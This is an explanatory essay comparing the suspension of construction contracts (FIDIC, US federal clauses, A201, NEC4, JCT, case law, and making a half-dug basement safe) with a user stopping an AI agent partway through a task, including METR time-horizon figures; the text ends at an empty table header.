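# Suspending unfinished construction work and making it safe, compared with stopping an AI agent partway

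## What a stop leaves behind on a building site and in an AI agent's work

In construction, a suspension is an order to stop all or part of the work while the contract stays in force and the work may later resume. Owners order suspensions because money runs short, a design turns out to be wrong, or something unexpected turns up in the ground. Somebody then has to look after the half-built structure until work resumes or the owner abandons it. A good deal of contract law and site practice deals with this period.

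A related problem arises when a user stops an AI agent before it has finished. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, and by the time it is stopped it may have changed files, placed orders or written to strangers. The two kinds of stop are worth comparing because in both fields the work can be in a worse condition halfway through than before it began or after it is finished. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the argument has to start from each field's own sources.

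### The half-built structure

A finished building largely holds itself up. The floors brace the walls, the roof keeps water off the frame, and the building's weight presses the foundations into the ground. During construction, temporary works do these jobs. Steel props hold back the sides of an excavation until permanent floors can take over. A temporary frame called falsework carries fresh concrete until it has hardened enough to carry itself. A new brick wall not yet tied to a floor or roof can blow over in a wind it would withstand in the completed building.

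If the underside of a basement slab lies five metres below the water table, groundwater pushes up on it with about five tonnes per square metre. A concrete slab one metre thick weighs about 2.5 tonnes per square metre. Unless piles or anchors hold the slab down, the weight of the storeys above has to make up the difference, and until those storeys are built, pumps must keep the water level low. If the pumps stop too early, the slab can crack or lift.

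A long pause can make a building site more dangerous even if nobody touches it. Pumps need power and someone to clear them, props need inspection, and covers over holes go missing. An engineer may have designed an excavation in clay to stand open for only a few months, because freshly cut clay softens and weakens as it takes up water.

### Suspension, termination and delay

The owner commissions and pays for the building, and the contractor builds it. Most large contracts also have a contract administrator, usually an engineer or architect, who issues instructions and certifies payments on the owner's behalf. The standard contracts of FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, call the owner the "Employer" and the administrator the "Engineer". According to In Principle's *Suspension and resumption of work under FIDIC contract terms*, the engineer orders a suspension at the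 owner's request, or at least with the owner's consent, and need not give a reason. The contractor must then stop building but does not hand back the site. Under Polish law, which the guide covers, construction is treated as continuing during the suspension, so the construction supervisor must still keep the records, keep intruders out and secure the site.

Termination ends the contract, and the contractor will not resume work. Delay means work is running late, whether or not anyone has given an order. Suspension, termination and delay may look the same from the street, but the parties' rights differ a great deal.

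US federal purchasing rules distinguish between suspending work, issuing a stop-work order and terminating a contract. Under Subpart 42.13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contracting officer (the official who manages the contract for the government) may suspend construction work for a reasonable period. Supply, research and service contracts use stop-work orders instead, which need approval from someone senior to the contracting officer. The order should describe the work to be stopped and tell the contractor what to do about subcontracts and further orders for materials. Before it expires, the officer must cancel it, extend it with the contractor's agreement, or terminate the contract. Officials who have already decided to terminate may not use a stop-work order in place of a termination notice. Another clause, mainly for supply contracts, covers delays that the officer causes without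 ordering a stop. The officer cannot use that clause to order a stop, and must act to end such a delay on learning of it.

An owner who treats delay alone as a ground for termination can end up liable for damages. In *Suspension and Termination*, a paper on English law and the FIDIC contracts, Gould (2012) describes a case in which a contractor was running late and the owner wrote twice in September 2006 to urge it on, the second time "as a matter of urgency". The owner terminated in November. The court held that the owner had neither set a completion date in the letters nor warned that it would treat the contract as over if the contractor missed that date. The owner's termination letter was therefore itself a repudiatory breach, meaning one so serious that the other party may treat the contract as at an end and claim damages.

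### Who has a right to stop

English common law, the law that judges have developed through their decisions, gives the owner who is paying for a building no right to halt the work at will. According to the law-firm note *Suspension of construction contracts and appointments* (2025), neither party can suspend work unless a statute or an express term of the contract allows it. Gould is a little more cautious, saying that an owner's order to stop can be a repudiation, depending on whether the contract contains a right to suspend and whether the owner has used it properly.

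Two old American cases show how a clause allowing work to be stopped changes the legal result. In *Derby v. Johnson* (Vermont, 1848), which concerned railway work, the court reasoned that an owner could face ruin if it had to keep paying for work that had become useless, for instance because the line had moved. The court thought it better to let the owner stop the work and to treat the stop as a breach of contract, with all the consequences of a breach. In *Perdue & Hill v. Road Improvement District No. 1* (Arkansas, 1923), the contract let the engineers on a road project stop work in bad weather or other unfavourable conditions. Their stop was not a breach unless they had acted arbitrarily or in bad faith. On this reasoning, an owner without such a clause can still stop the work, but it pays damages. The decisions come from two states, seventy-five years apart, so they illustrate the point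 but do not settle it for every court.

Even a permitted stop raises the question of how long the contractor must wait. In *Guerini Stone Co v. Carlin Const Co*, the plaintiff ended the contract more than two months after work stopped. The trial judge told the jury, in substance, that if nobody could tell when work would resume, the plaintiff did not have to wait indefinitely for the government to allow it. Modern suspension clauses usually set the waiting period instead of leaving it to a jury.

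English law also requires an express term for ending the contract outright "for convenience", i.e. without any fault by the other side, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In France, article 1794 of the Civil Code allows an owner to terminate a works contract unilaterally without such a term, provided it compensates the contractor.

Contractors sometimes want to stop as well, most often because the owner has not paid. In Great Britain, section 112 of the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996* gives them the right to suspend work for non-payment after at least seven days' notice stating their grounds. The right ends when the owner pays in full, and the time lost does not count against the contractor's deadline. Since amendments that took effect in 2011, the contractor may suspend any or all of its obligations, so it can choose to stop the part of the work whose absence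 will trouble the owner most. The amendments also require the owner to pay a reasonable amount towards the costs of the suspension, which include leaving the site and coming back, according to the *Suspension of construction contracts and appointments* note.

The right to suspend is narrow. A contractor that suspends work when no payment is due commits a repudiatory breach of its own. The Act applies only to work in England, Wales and Scotland, as Gould points out. Elsewhere, a contractor working under English law needs a clause like the one in the FIDIC forms, which allows it to suspend or slow down after 21 days' notice. A&O Shearman's *Watts at stake when there's a delay* reports a 2022 decision, Energy Works v MW, in which the contractor blamed its delay on the owner's alleged failure to supply suitable refuse-derived fuel. The judge had "no hesitation" in finding that a party has no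 general right to withhold performance because the other is in breach. Its main remedy is a claim for damages. In the United States, Bradley's *You've Gotta Fight For Your Right To Get Paid* (2021) warns that an unpaid contractor that walks off the job may commit the "first breach" itself, unless the contract has a stop-work clause like the one in the American Institute of Architects' standard wording.

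### What a stopped agent leaves behind

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on anything, it writes out a request in a fixed format, e.g. to open a file, run a command or send a message. This is a tool call. Ordinary software around the model, the harness, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished or the harness cuts it off. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the word "scaffold" for the same thing. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

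The harness is the natural place to stop an agent. It can block the next tool call, or an operator can kill the whole process. Neither reverses a call that has already gone through, such as one that altered a file, sent an email or paid a supplier.

Open transactions, dealings begun but not completed, are harder to see. If a program stops partway through a group of database changes, the database will normally discard the whole group. This protection covers only changes inside the database that the program had not yet made final. An unpaid booking on another company's computers stays open until it lapses or somebody cancels it. Killing the process may also destroy the record of the agent's planned next steps, unless the harness saved a copy.

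How much an agent can leave unfinished depends on how large a job people can usefully give it, and that has grown quickly. METR measures this by "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the time horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article on the update, that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the length of task is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information.

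The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same held for the newer tasks, a horizon estimated at a 40-hour work week could be as short as about 17 hours, which is still more than two days' work, or as long as about 92.

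A time horizon doesn't show how long an agent runs by the clock. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A week's worth of changes might therefore go through in a day, which gives a person watching correspondingly less time to notice a mistake. The tasks used to measure time horizons are also mostly software work with clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier jobs. Faisal also reports an estimate by the writer Ramez Naam that the horizon for 80% success on real tasks is only about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI. If that is right, many long jobs will break off or go wrong partway without anyone ordering a stop.

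### Two examples

A contractor has dug a deep basement in a town street, beside a row of old houses. Two levels of hired steel props hold the retaining walls apart, and pumps keep the water down. The permanent floors that will replace the props have not been built yet. On a Friday the owner's lender withdraws, and the owner orders all work to stop. Concrete for the lowest floor is booked for Monday. Casting that floor would make the hole safer, but it is the kind of work the owner has just ordered the contractor to stop.

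A shopkeeper asks an agent to switch the shop to a new wholesaler. The agent cancels the standing order with the old wholesaler and changes half the product codes in the shop's database. It also reserves a first delivery from the new wholesaler, who will hold the goods for 48 hours without a deposit, and promises by email that payment will follow. The shopkeeper then notices a wrong price on the website and stops the agent. Customers can now order goods that neither wholesaler is due to deliver.

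After a stop, props and pumps on the building site cost money every week, and the shop using the agent loses sales or pays someone to sort out the catalogue, so the first dispute is over who bears these costs, especially when the party being stopped has done nothing wrong. Someone also has to make the unfinished work safe. The contractor or agent has the most information about it, but the owner or shopkeeper may no longer trust that party to touch it. The hardest disagreement is over whether an order to stop allows any further step, such as pouring Monday's concrete or sending one more email to the wholesaler.

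## Two rules on who bears the cost of a suspension

Construction contracts generally follow one of two rules on who pays for an idle site. Under a priced-in rule, the contractor should have allowed for some stoppage in its bid because it is an ordinary risk of building. Under an owner-pays rule, the owner pays for the consequences from the first day because it ordered the suspension. US federal construction contracts follow a softened version of the priced-in rule, while the main private and international standard forms follow the owner-pays rule.

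### The case for pricing it in

Suppose a bidder expects the owner to stop one job in ten, at a cost of $300,000 each time. Under a priced-in rule, the bidder adds $30,000 to every bid. Under an owner-pays rule, the bidder adds nothing, and the owner pays $300,000 on one job in ten. The owner spends the same on average either way, but a priced-in rule gives the owner a price it can budget for and the contractor a strong motive to keep costs down while work is stopped. The contractor knows whether the crane can go to another site and which workers it can spare, and it will probably look harder for savings if the money is its own.

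Consent also matters, because a contractor that signs a contract allowing the owner to interrupt the work knows that an interruption may happen. The US Supreme Court relied on this point in 1942, in a dispute that began in 1932 at Togus, Maine, where the government was building a home for veterans.

One contractor had 250 days to put up the building. Another, the D. C. Engineering Company, was to install the plumbing, heating and electrical equipment and finish at the same time. When its superintendent arrived with tools and equipment in early June 1932, the government had stopped the building work because the soil was unsuitable. The government changed the building's location, and the company could not start until October. It had paid overheads all summer, and its workers then did much of the job outdoors in the cold.

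The government gave the company more time but would not pay for the delay. For the extra period, it waived liquidated damages, the fixed daily sum that a contractor owes for finishing late. The company sued for about $26,000. The Court of Claims, which then heard money claims against the federal government, attributed $13,600 of this to the company's own poor estimate and finances, and $3,000 to delays by the two contractors. It awarded the remaining $9,349, but the Supreme Court reversed the award.

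In *United States v. Rice*, Justice Black (1942) found that the delay did not breach the contract, because the government had never promised to have the building ready by a fixed day. The dates were tentative, and the government had kept the right to make changes and even to suspend part of the construction. The company therefore had only the remedies written into the contract, which provided for an "equitable adjustment" if a change altered the amount due or the time required. If a new design needed more steel, the government would pay for it, but if the work needed more time, the government would allow only more time. The extension was valuable because without it the company could have owed liquidated damages or lost the contract. But the contract did not compensate the company for unchanged work that cost more because it was done later.

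Much of this reasoning came from a 1926 case about heating systems at the Norfolk Navy Yard, in which the U.S. Supreme Court thought it obvious that the completion date was provisional. The Court followed both decisions in a later case about the wages of supervisors who had stood by during delays. Three justices dissented, arguing that the government had taken on obligations by giving the contractor notice to proceed.

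*Rice* is weakest in assuming that contractors price in the risk. A company whose estimate was already too low is unlikely to have set money aside for four idle months. Competitive bidding makes this worse, because a bidder that allows nothing for stoppages can undercut one that allows a sensible amount.

### The federal Suspension of Work clause

A clause later added to federal construction contracts softens the result in *Rice*. The current version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.242-14 Suspension of Work* (1984), is used in fixed-price contracts for construction and for architects' and engineers' services. It allows the contracting officer to suspend all or any part of the work by written order for as long as the officer thinks appropriate "for the convenience of the Government", with no maximum period.

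The government pays only if the stop lasts unreasonably long, and then only for the excess. The clause does not define "unreasonable". The contractor bears the cost of a reasonable stop, as under *Rice*.

The interruption must also come from the contracting officer, but it doesn't require a formal order. It can also result from the officer failing to act, for example by not approving a drawing within the time set by the contract, or within a reasonable time if the contract sets none. The government owes nothing to the extent that something else, such as bad weather or the contractor's own mistakes, would have stopped the work anyway. It also owes nothing under this clause if another part of the contract provides for an adjustment or rules one out.

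If the contractor meets these conditions, it recovers the extra costs that the unreasonable part of the suspension necessarily caused, but no profit. Other clauses cover extra time.

Under the notice rule, if there was no suspension order, the contractor cannot recover costs it incurred more than 20 days before it gave written notice of the problem. For example, if an officer holds a drawing for 60 days and the contractor first writes on day 50, it cannot recover its costs for the first 30 days, however unreasonable the delay. The 20-day rule does not apply to a formal suspension order, presumably because the officer who signed the order already knows about it. In either case, the contractor must state the amount of its claim in writing as soon as practicable after the stop ends, and no later than final payment.

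The wording dates from April 1984, and a recent overhaul of the federal purchasing rules seems not to have changed it. Following a 2025 executive order, departments have been adopting rewritten versions of the regulation part by part. Olivia Bradley's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025) put the new text into effect at the Department of Commerce. The rewrite cuts Part 42, on contract administration, from 17 subparts to 13. Her list of revisions includes only one clause from that part, on penalties for unallowable costs. The edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that took effect on 13 March 2026 still contained the 1984 clause.

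### What counts as unreasonable

Contractors have had no definition to go on, so they have had to find out case by case. In *Chaney and James Construction Company v. United States*, Judge Durfee (1970) dealt with a series of stoppages at an air traffic control centre in Nashua, New Hampshire. The Federal Aviation Agency issued more than 100 change orders during the job. In March 1962 it told the contractor to stop work on 17 items, including the plaster ceilings, while it considered new decor. The agency's appeals panel held that an owner may take a reasonable time to consider a change, but that 55 days of this stop were more than was reasonable. It awarded the contractor $35,129.25. The contractor wanted payment for about sixteen weeks because it had been ready to start plastering, but the court refused.

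Durfee treated delays caused by the government's own faulty drawings differently. The agency's drawings for a system to wash down the roof contained a discrepancy, and correcting it held up the work for 61 days. The panel had counted only 31 of those days as excessive, but Durfee made the government liable for all 61. He reasoned that the government vouches for its specifications, so a delay caused by errors in them is unreasonable from the first day.

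The same case shows that a claim can fail when something else would have caused the same problem. The agency took almost four months to respond to a drawing of an electrical duct, and the contractor claimed $104,154.12 for the consequences. The contractor got nothing because, on the evidence the panel accepted, switchgear it was to install had arrived defective and would have left the building without permanent power anyway.

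Later in 1970 the same court decided a much larger claim. The contractor building Cougar Dam in Oregon had expected sound foundation material at a certain level. Instead it found an ancient river gorge about 80 feet deeper, and the government had the contractor explore, dig out and refill the gorge before building the dam any higher. The dam did not progress from 20 April 1960 to 12 June 1961. The government paid over $2 million for the extra digging and filling but refused to pay for idle equipment and the indirect costs of finishing late.

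The U.S. Court of Claims' *Merritt-Chapman & Scott Corporation v. the United States* (1970) made the government liable for those as well. The government had never issued a suspension order, but it had stopped work on the dam, and the court treated this as a "constructive" suspension. It did not matter whether anyone was to blame for the gorge. A stop can last so long that a contractor cannot reasonably be expected to bear the cost, and 419 days was long enough. The government had not argued that some shorter part of the delay was reasonable, so the court did not have to decide how much delay would have been. One of its precedents was Judge Laramore's 1963 opinion in *T. C. Bateson Construction Company v. The United States*, a case in which picket lines had stopped a job for 38 days.

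The government relied on *Rice*, but the *Rice* contract had no clause promising payment for a suspension. The U.S. Court of Claims also noted that the government had since rewritten its standard clauses on changes so that an equitable adjustment also covered the added cost of unchanged work. *Rice* therefore applies much less widely today than it did in 1942, though its reasoning survives in the rule that contractors are paid for a suspension only if it is "unreasonable".

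Two recent decisions show how much of the cost a contractor can still bear because of that word. Both come from the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears contract disputes with the US military, and both involve dams run by the Army Corps of Engineers.

Hurricane Harvey reached Texas on 25 August 2017 and flooded Granite Construction's work at two dams in Houston. On 5 September the Corps suspended much of the work for 49 days, backdated to 28 August and ending on 15 October. It later paid for 30 of those days, at about $12,300 a day. It refused to pay $233,779 for the other 19, saying Granite should have expected that much bad weather anyway. The board had already ruled that the Corps could not subtract weather days in this way, but Granite still lost. In *Granite Construction Company*, Judge Eyester held in November 2023 that all 49 days were reasonable. The Corps had used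 flood models, consulted Granite's project manager and allowed time for repairs. Granite's daily reports recorded that flooding prevented critical work, and Granite had asked for more time on some items the day after the suspension ended. On this reasoning, the clause had not required the Corps to pay for the first 30 days either.

Eyester also required the contractor to show that the unreasonable delay had pushed back the completion date. This is hard to reconcile with *Chaney and James*, in which a delay to any part of the work was enough if it raised the contractor's costs. A contractor today would be wise to prepare for the stricter test.

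Gideon Contracting was repairing a concrete water conduit in an Oklahoma dam under a $996,990 order. The Corps stopped the job twice in 2021 to let water out through the conduit, for 20 days in March and 94 days from May to August. In *Gideon Contracting, LLC*, Judge Melnick decided in May 2025 that Gideon could recover for ten of the 114 days, three from the first stop and seven from the second.

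The contract allowed the Corps to consider releasing water once the lake reached 451 feet, and required a release at 462 feet. In March the lake was only at 448 feet, so the Corps stopped the work too early. But Gideon had agreed to lowering the lake to 438 feet, and Melnick held that a stop Gideon wanted was not unreasonable. The Corps kept releasing water for three days after the lake fell below 438 feet, which nobody could explain, and it owed Gideon compensation for those days.

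By the time of the second order, the lake was above 451 feet. The release took more than two months instead of the predicted two and a half weeks, but the contract allowed it, and a stop the contract provides for cannot be unreasonable while it serves its intended purpose. The seven payable days came at the end, when the lake was back at 438 feet and the Corps kept the contractor out for another week only because rain was forecast.

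The two decisions treat the Corps's water releases differently. In *Granite* the releases were part of the emergency, so the hurricane was the cause of the stop. In *Gideon* the Corps argued that unusually heavy rain was an act of God, so it owed the contractor at most extra time. Melnick rejected this because the Corps had decided to open the dam, and the parties had foreseen in the contract that it would. Winning this point did the contractor little good, because most of the resulting delay was reasonable given that the releases had been foreseen.

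### The case for making the owner pay

An owner decides when to stop work and for how long, and the order usually results from the owner's own money trouble or design problem. It therefore seems fair that the owner should pay, and this idea is older than *Rice*. In 1876 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* that the government was liable for a builder's actual losses after improperly suspending his work. Modern clauses require payment even when the suspension is proper.

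A large public owner with hundreds of jobs in progress can absorb a $300,000 bill for a stop on some of them, but the same bill can ruin a small plumbing firm. A firm that knows this will either add more than $30,000 to its bid to cover the risk or not bid. The commissioner whose opinion the court adopted in the Cougar Dam case described the government's suspension and changes clauses as "contingency-removing". A bidder that trusts the owner to pay for a stop can leave the allowance out of its price.

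The American Institute of Architects' *AIA Document A201* (2017) contains the standard conditions most familiar to private owners in the United States. Section 14.3 lets the owner order the contractor in writing to "suspend, delay or interrupt" the work without cause, for as long as the owner decides. It uses the same verbs as the federal clause but has different payment terms. The owner must adjust the price and completion date for any added cost or time the stop causes, and the price adjustment includes profit. The contractor does not have to show that the stop was unreasonably long.

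The exceptions in A201 are narrower too. The federal clause reduces the payment if any other cause would have stopped the work, while A201 reduces it only if the contractor is responsible for that cause. The owner also pays nothing under section 14.3 if another provision already grants or denies an adjustment for the same costs.

FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017) gives the contractor similar rights on international projects. The engineer's instruction must state the date and cause of the suspension, whereas the 1999 edition allowed but did not require the engineer to give a cause. The contractor bears the cost to the extent that it is responsible for the cause, for example through dangerous workmanship. Otherwise, clause 8.10 entitles it to more time and to "Cost Plus Profit" for both the suspension and the restart. The profit is a percentage written into the contract,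 or 5% if the parties left it blank.

The contractor cannot charge the owner for fixing its own bad work, or for damage caused by breaching its duty to protect the works. It must notify the engineer of its claim within 28 days of becoming aware of the delay or cost. This is harsher than the federal 20-day rule because a contractor that misses the date can lose the whole claim, not just the early part.

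Clause 8.11 covers equipment and materials still at the factory, such as a finished set of pumps that the owner no longer wants delivered. Once the suspension has lasted more than 28 days, the contractor can claim the value of such items if they were due to be ready during the suspension. The contractor must also show that they meet the contract and mark them as the owner's property.

The two main British contract forms follow the same rule. Under NEC4, an instruction to stop work is a "compensation event" unless the contractor's fault led to it. The contractor gets more time and is paid its costs plus a fee that covers profit. Under the JCT Standard Building Contract, the architect may postpone any part of the work, and the contractor can claim more time and its "direct loss and/or expense".

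In the example of the basement in the town street, where the lender withdrew on a Friday, the owner would owe the cost of hiring the props and running the pumps from the day it stopped the work under any of these forms. On a federal contract, the contractor would first have to show that the stop had gone on too long.

### How long a suspension may last

Even a fully paid contractor may not want to wait indefinitely, because its best people are tied up and it may have had to turn down other jobs. Most standard forms therefore limit how long it must wait. Under clause 8.12 of the FIDIC form, the contractor may ask permission to proceed after 84 days of suspension. If the engineer has not allowed work to restart within another 28 days, the contractor can agree to keep waiting, usually on negotiated terms. Alternatively, it can send a second notice and treat the suspended part as removed from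 the contract, after which it no longer has to look after that part. If the owner has suspended all the work, the contractor can terminate the contract. The owner therefore has at least 112 days to decide whether to restart the work before the contractor can remove part of it or terminate.

| Contract | Does the owner pay for a stop it orders? | Does the payment include profit? | Limit on a long stop |
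|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Acquisition Regulation, construction (52.242-14) | Only for the unreasonable part | No | None stated |
| Federal stop-work order, supplies and services (52.242-15) | Yes | Yes | Order lapses after 90 days unless both sides extend it |
| American Institute of Architects, A201 | Yes | Yes | Contractor may terminate once repeated stops of the entire work exceed 120 days in any 365, or the whole scheduled construction time if shorter |
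| FIDIC, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Contractor may omit the work or terminate after 84 days plus 28 |
| NEC4 | Yes | Yes, through the fee | Termination possible after 13 weeks if the stop affects substantial work |
| JCT Standard Building Contract | Yes | Only as part of a proven loss | Contractor may terminate after two months, or another period the parties choose, if substantially all the work has stopped |

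The A201 form has a separate limit for an owner that neglects its obligations instead of ordering a stop. If the owner's repeated failures stop the work for 60 days in a row, the contractor may terminate the contract on seven days' notice and recover profit on the work it had not done.

The federal government gives its suppliers better terms than its builders when it stops their work. If a stop-work order under clause 52.242-15 raises the contractor's costs, the government owes an equitable adjustment in the price, the delivery schedule or both, and the contractor does not have to show that the stop was unreasonable. The contractor has 30 days after the stoppage ends to request the adjustment. In another 1942 case, the Supreme Court held that an equitable adjustment for extra work included a customary profit.

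It is not obvious why the two groups should have different rules. One possible reason is that weather and bad ground interrupt building work more often than factory work, so some idle time is normal for a builder. But this does not explain why a builder should bear the cost when an official stops the job to consider the decor.

The 90-day limit decided part of a dispute over air cargo pallets in January 2026. According to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, the US Air Force had given the contract to Wolverine Tube, and the previous supplier protested. The Air Force sent Wolverine a stop-work order citing clause 52.242-15. After the protest ended, the Air Force did not cancel or extend the order, or terminate the contract. Once the 90 days had passed, Wolverine resumed work, bought tooling and ordered a large quantity of materials. More than a year later, the Air Force terminated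 the contract and refused to pay most of the company's costs, arguing that the stop-work order had remained in force.

The Air Force argued that it should have cited a different clause, meant for protests, which has no 90-day limit. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals applied the clause the Air Force had actually cited, so the order had lapsed and Wolverine was right to resume. The board also rejected the claim that a contractor may incur no costs under a stop-work order. The contractor has to take reasonable steps to keep them down. Wolverine has not yet won most of its money, though. Under the contract, any materials it bought before the Air Force approved the first pallets were at its own risk, and Inside Government Contracts reports that the board left open whether many of the costs were reasonable.

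### Careless stops and missing ones

When the contractor has already put an allowance for suspensions in its bid, the owner has little reason to hurry, because it pays the contractor nothing extra for another day of stoppage. The cases show some signs of this. At Cougar Dam the government issued about sixteen change orders one at a time and, in the commissioner's words, "without any sense of urgency", though the Corps's own appeals board was not convinced that a single order would have saved any time. In Oklahoma the Corps kept Gideon's workers away for a week because it might rain.

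Defenders of the federal clause can answer that the government had to pay in both cases. The word "unreasonable" is meant to make owners pay for careless stops but not for careful ones. Accident law can similarly make people pay for all the harm they cause or only for harm they cause carelessly. Liability for carelessness alone can work well if courts can recognize carelessness cheaply and reliably.

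These cases suggest that settling what is owed for a suspension is slow and difficult. Granite waited six years for a decision about $233,779. Gideon waited almost four to learn that ten days were payable, and the two sides still had to settle the amount. Before the case reached the board, one official had approved $250,000 in an internal document. The Corps later offered $4,279.13 for a single day, then offered nothing. If the government's own staff disagree this much about a stop that has already happened, a bidder has little hope of pricing one in advance. Many contractors who lose only a few days will decide not to claim.

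An owner-pays rule still gives most owners good reason to stop when they should. If an engineer sees a crack, and a stop costs $100,000 while carrying on means a one-in-five chance of $1 million in damage, the owner should stop, because the expected damage is $200,000. The usual complaint, that fear of the bill will deter owners from stopping, holds when the damage would fall on somebody else, such as the people in the old houses beside the basement, or when an official's budget covers the stop but not the collapse.

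A priced-in rule shifts some of the temptation to carry on from the owner to the contractor. A crew that finds soft clay at the bottom of an excavation knows that reporting it may mean weeks of unpaid waiting, and the crew will usually see the clay before the owner does. These cases do not show how often either side has kept quiet for this reason, so it is hard to say which rule leads to fewer warnings.

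*Granite* is a harder case for the owner-pays rule because water had stopped much of the work before the Corps wrote its letter. If signing a suspension order makes an owner liable for the whole stop, the owner may prefer not to sign, and the contractor will not know whether to keep its crews ready. A well-drafted clause can reduce this problem by limiting payment to costs that the order itself caused, as section 14.3 of A201 does. The doctrine of constructive suspension discourages owners from stopping the work in practice without a written order.

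The owner-pays rule seems better for stops that the owner chooses, including those that follow from its finances, its design or a change of mind. Pricing in makes more sense for interruptions that neither side controls and both can foresee, as long as the contract gives bidders enough information to estimate the cost. Gideon's contract did this rather well by stating the lake levels at which the Corps could stop the work and pointing to a website with charts of past levels. A bidder could look up how often the lake had risen above 451 feet and add a sum for it. Bidders have no comparable way to look up how many days a board will later consider reasonable.

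## The duty to protect unfinished works, and how a site is made safe

A contractor that receives a suspension order must stop building and, under clause 8.9 of the FIDIC form, "protect, store and secure" the suspended works against deterioration, loss or damage. This duty applies even when the contractor's own bad workmanship led to the suspension.

### Legal duties during a suspension

Two other parts of the FIDIC form apply whether or not anyone is building. Clause 4.8 requires the contractor to fence, light, guard and watch the works until the owner takes them over. It must also provide any footways, guards and fences that the public and the neighbours need because of the construction. Clause 17, on care of the works, makes the contractor responsible for loss of or damage to the works before the owner takes over. The contractor must repair damage at its own cost unless the cause is on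 a list of exceptions. The list includes war, riots, earthquakes, acts of the owner's own staff, and mistakes in the owner's design that a careful contractor would not have noticed before bidding.

If thieves strip the copper cable out of a basement where work is suspended, clause 17 requires the contractor to replace the cable, even if the contractor had hired a competent guard. If an earthquake cracks the walls, the contractor repairs them on the engineer's instruction and the owner pays. If the damage results partly from a cause listed in the clause, such as an earthquake, and partly from the contractor's own failings, the owner and contractor share the cost.

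The phrase "care of the works" means slightly different things in different countries. In a commentary on the 1999 edition, the law firm Howard Kennedy notes that lawyers in civil-law countries understand it as the risk of accidental damage. The German Civil Code leaves that risk with the contractor until the owner accepts the work. Courts in civil-law countries are also more likely than English courts to interfere with how a contract divides the risks.

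American private contracts are milder. The suspension clause in the American Institute of Architects' *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017), the A201 form, contains no protection duty. That duty comes from article 10, which applies throughout the contract. The contractor must take reasonable precautions to protect people, the work, stored materials and neighbouring property, including trees, lawns and pavements. Article 10 requires the contractor to put right damage to the work only if it, or someone it answers for, helped cause the damage and the project's property insurance does not cover the loss. A claim for the stolen cable would therefore go to the insurer first.

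The federal clause, *52.236-7 Permits and Responsibilities* (1991), is harsher than either. It makes the contractor responsible for all materials delivered and all work performed until the government accepts the entire job, except for any finished unit the government has accepted early. The contractor is responsible for harm to other people or their property only if it was at fault, but it is responsible for its own unfinished work regardless of fault, and the clause makes no exception for storms, wars or suspensions. The construction lawyer Nicole Wolfe describes the clause's language as broad and says it moves substantial risk to the contractor.

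A construction contract binds only its parties, who do not include the people in the old houses beside the basement. In Great Britain, *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* add duties that the owner and contractor cannot waive by agreement. Regulation 19 covers any structure that construction work has left in "a temporary state of weakness or instability", which fairly describes a half-dug basement. Where people could be in danger, the contractor must take "all practicable steps" to prevent a collapse. English lawyers treat this as stricter than "so far as is reasonably practicable", the wording of several nearby regulations, because that wording allows a contractor to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk.

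There may be a gap here, because the duties fall on a contractor "carrying out construction work" and a suspended contractor could say that it is no longer doing any. That argument would be risky. Regulation 19 is about weakness that construction work has caused, and a contractor that still controls the site has duties to the public under general health and safety law anyway.

### Making the basement safe

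In the basement example, the owner stops work on a Friday, with props holding the retaining walls apart, pumps running and concrete for the lowest floor due on Monday.

Engineers design an excavation like this in stages and calculate the forces on the walls and props for each one, often assuming the stage will last only a few weeks. The contractor therefore has to ask its engineer whether the present stage can stand for months and, if not, which is the nearest stage that can.

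Friday's stage is a poor place to stop. Below the lower props, only the soil at the bottom of the hole keeps the feet of the walls from moving inwards, and if that soil is clay, a long pause will weaken it. The nearest stable stage is the completed lowest floor, which would brace the feet of the walls like a very stiff prop and cover the clay. Reaching it takes a day of concreting and perhaps a week or more for the concrete to gain strength.

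But once the contractor pours the floor, groundwater can lift it if the pumps fail, because the one-metre slab described earlier is about 2.5 tonnes per square metre too light to resist. An open hole would flood instead, which makes a mess, but the water presses back on the walls and the ground beneath, so the walls may stay standing. A contractor that pours on Monday should therefore leave relief pipes through the slab, so that if the pumps stop, water comes up the pipes and floods the basement instead of lifting the floor.

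If the owner will not pay for the floor, the contractor can spread a thin layer of weak concrete to keep the clay dry. It can also bank soil against the feet of the walls, or install a third level of props. These are all new work too, and none is as good as the floor. Somebody will also have to dig out any banked soil later.

The two existing levels of props must stay, so the contractor has to keep hiring them. *Structural stability during alteration, demolition and dismantling*, from the British safety regulator HSE, says that a competent person should decide how temporary supports work and how to design them. Regulation 19 requires the contractor to maintain them so that they can carry any foreseeable load. A long pause changes which loads are foreseeable. An unrestrained steel prop 20 metres long would grow by about five millimetres if it warmed by 20°C. Here the retaining walls hold the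 prop's ends, so the force in it rises instead. An engineer who expected the props to be gone by May therefore has to check them again for July temperatures.

Pumping needs no new construction, but without workers on site to restart it within minutes, a pump that stops can stay off all weekend. The contractor will normally have to add a standby pump with its own power supply and an alarm that phones someone. Pumping for months can also do harm, because lowering the groundwater makes some soft soils compress, and nearby houses may settle as a result.

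The remaining steps are simpler.

| Step | Engineering reason | New work after the stop order |
|---|---|---|
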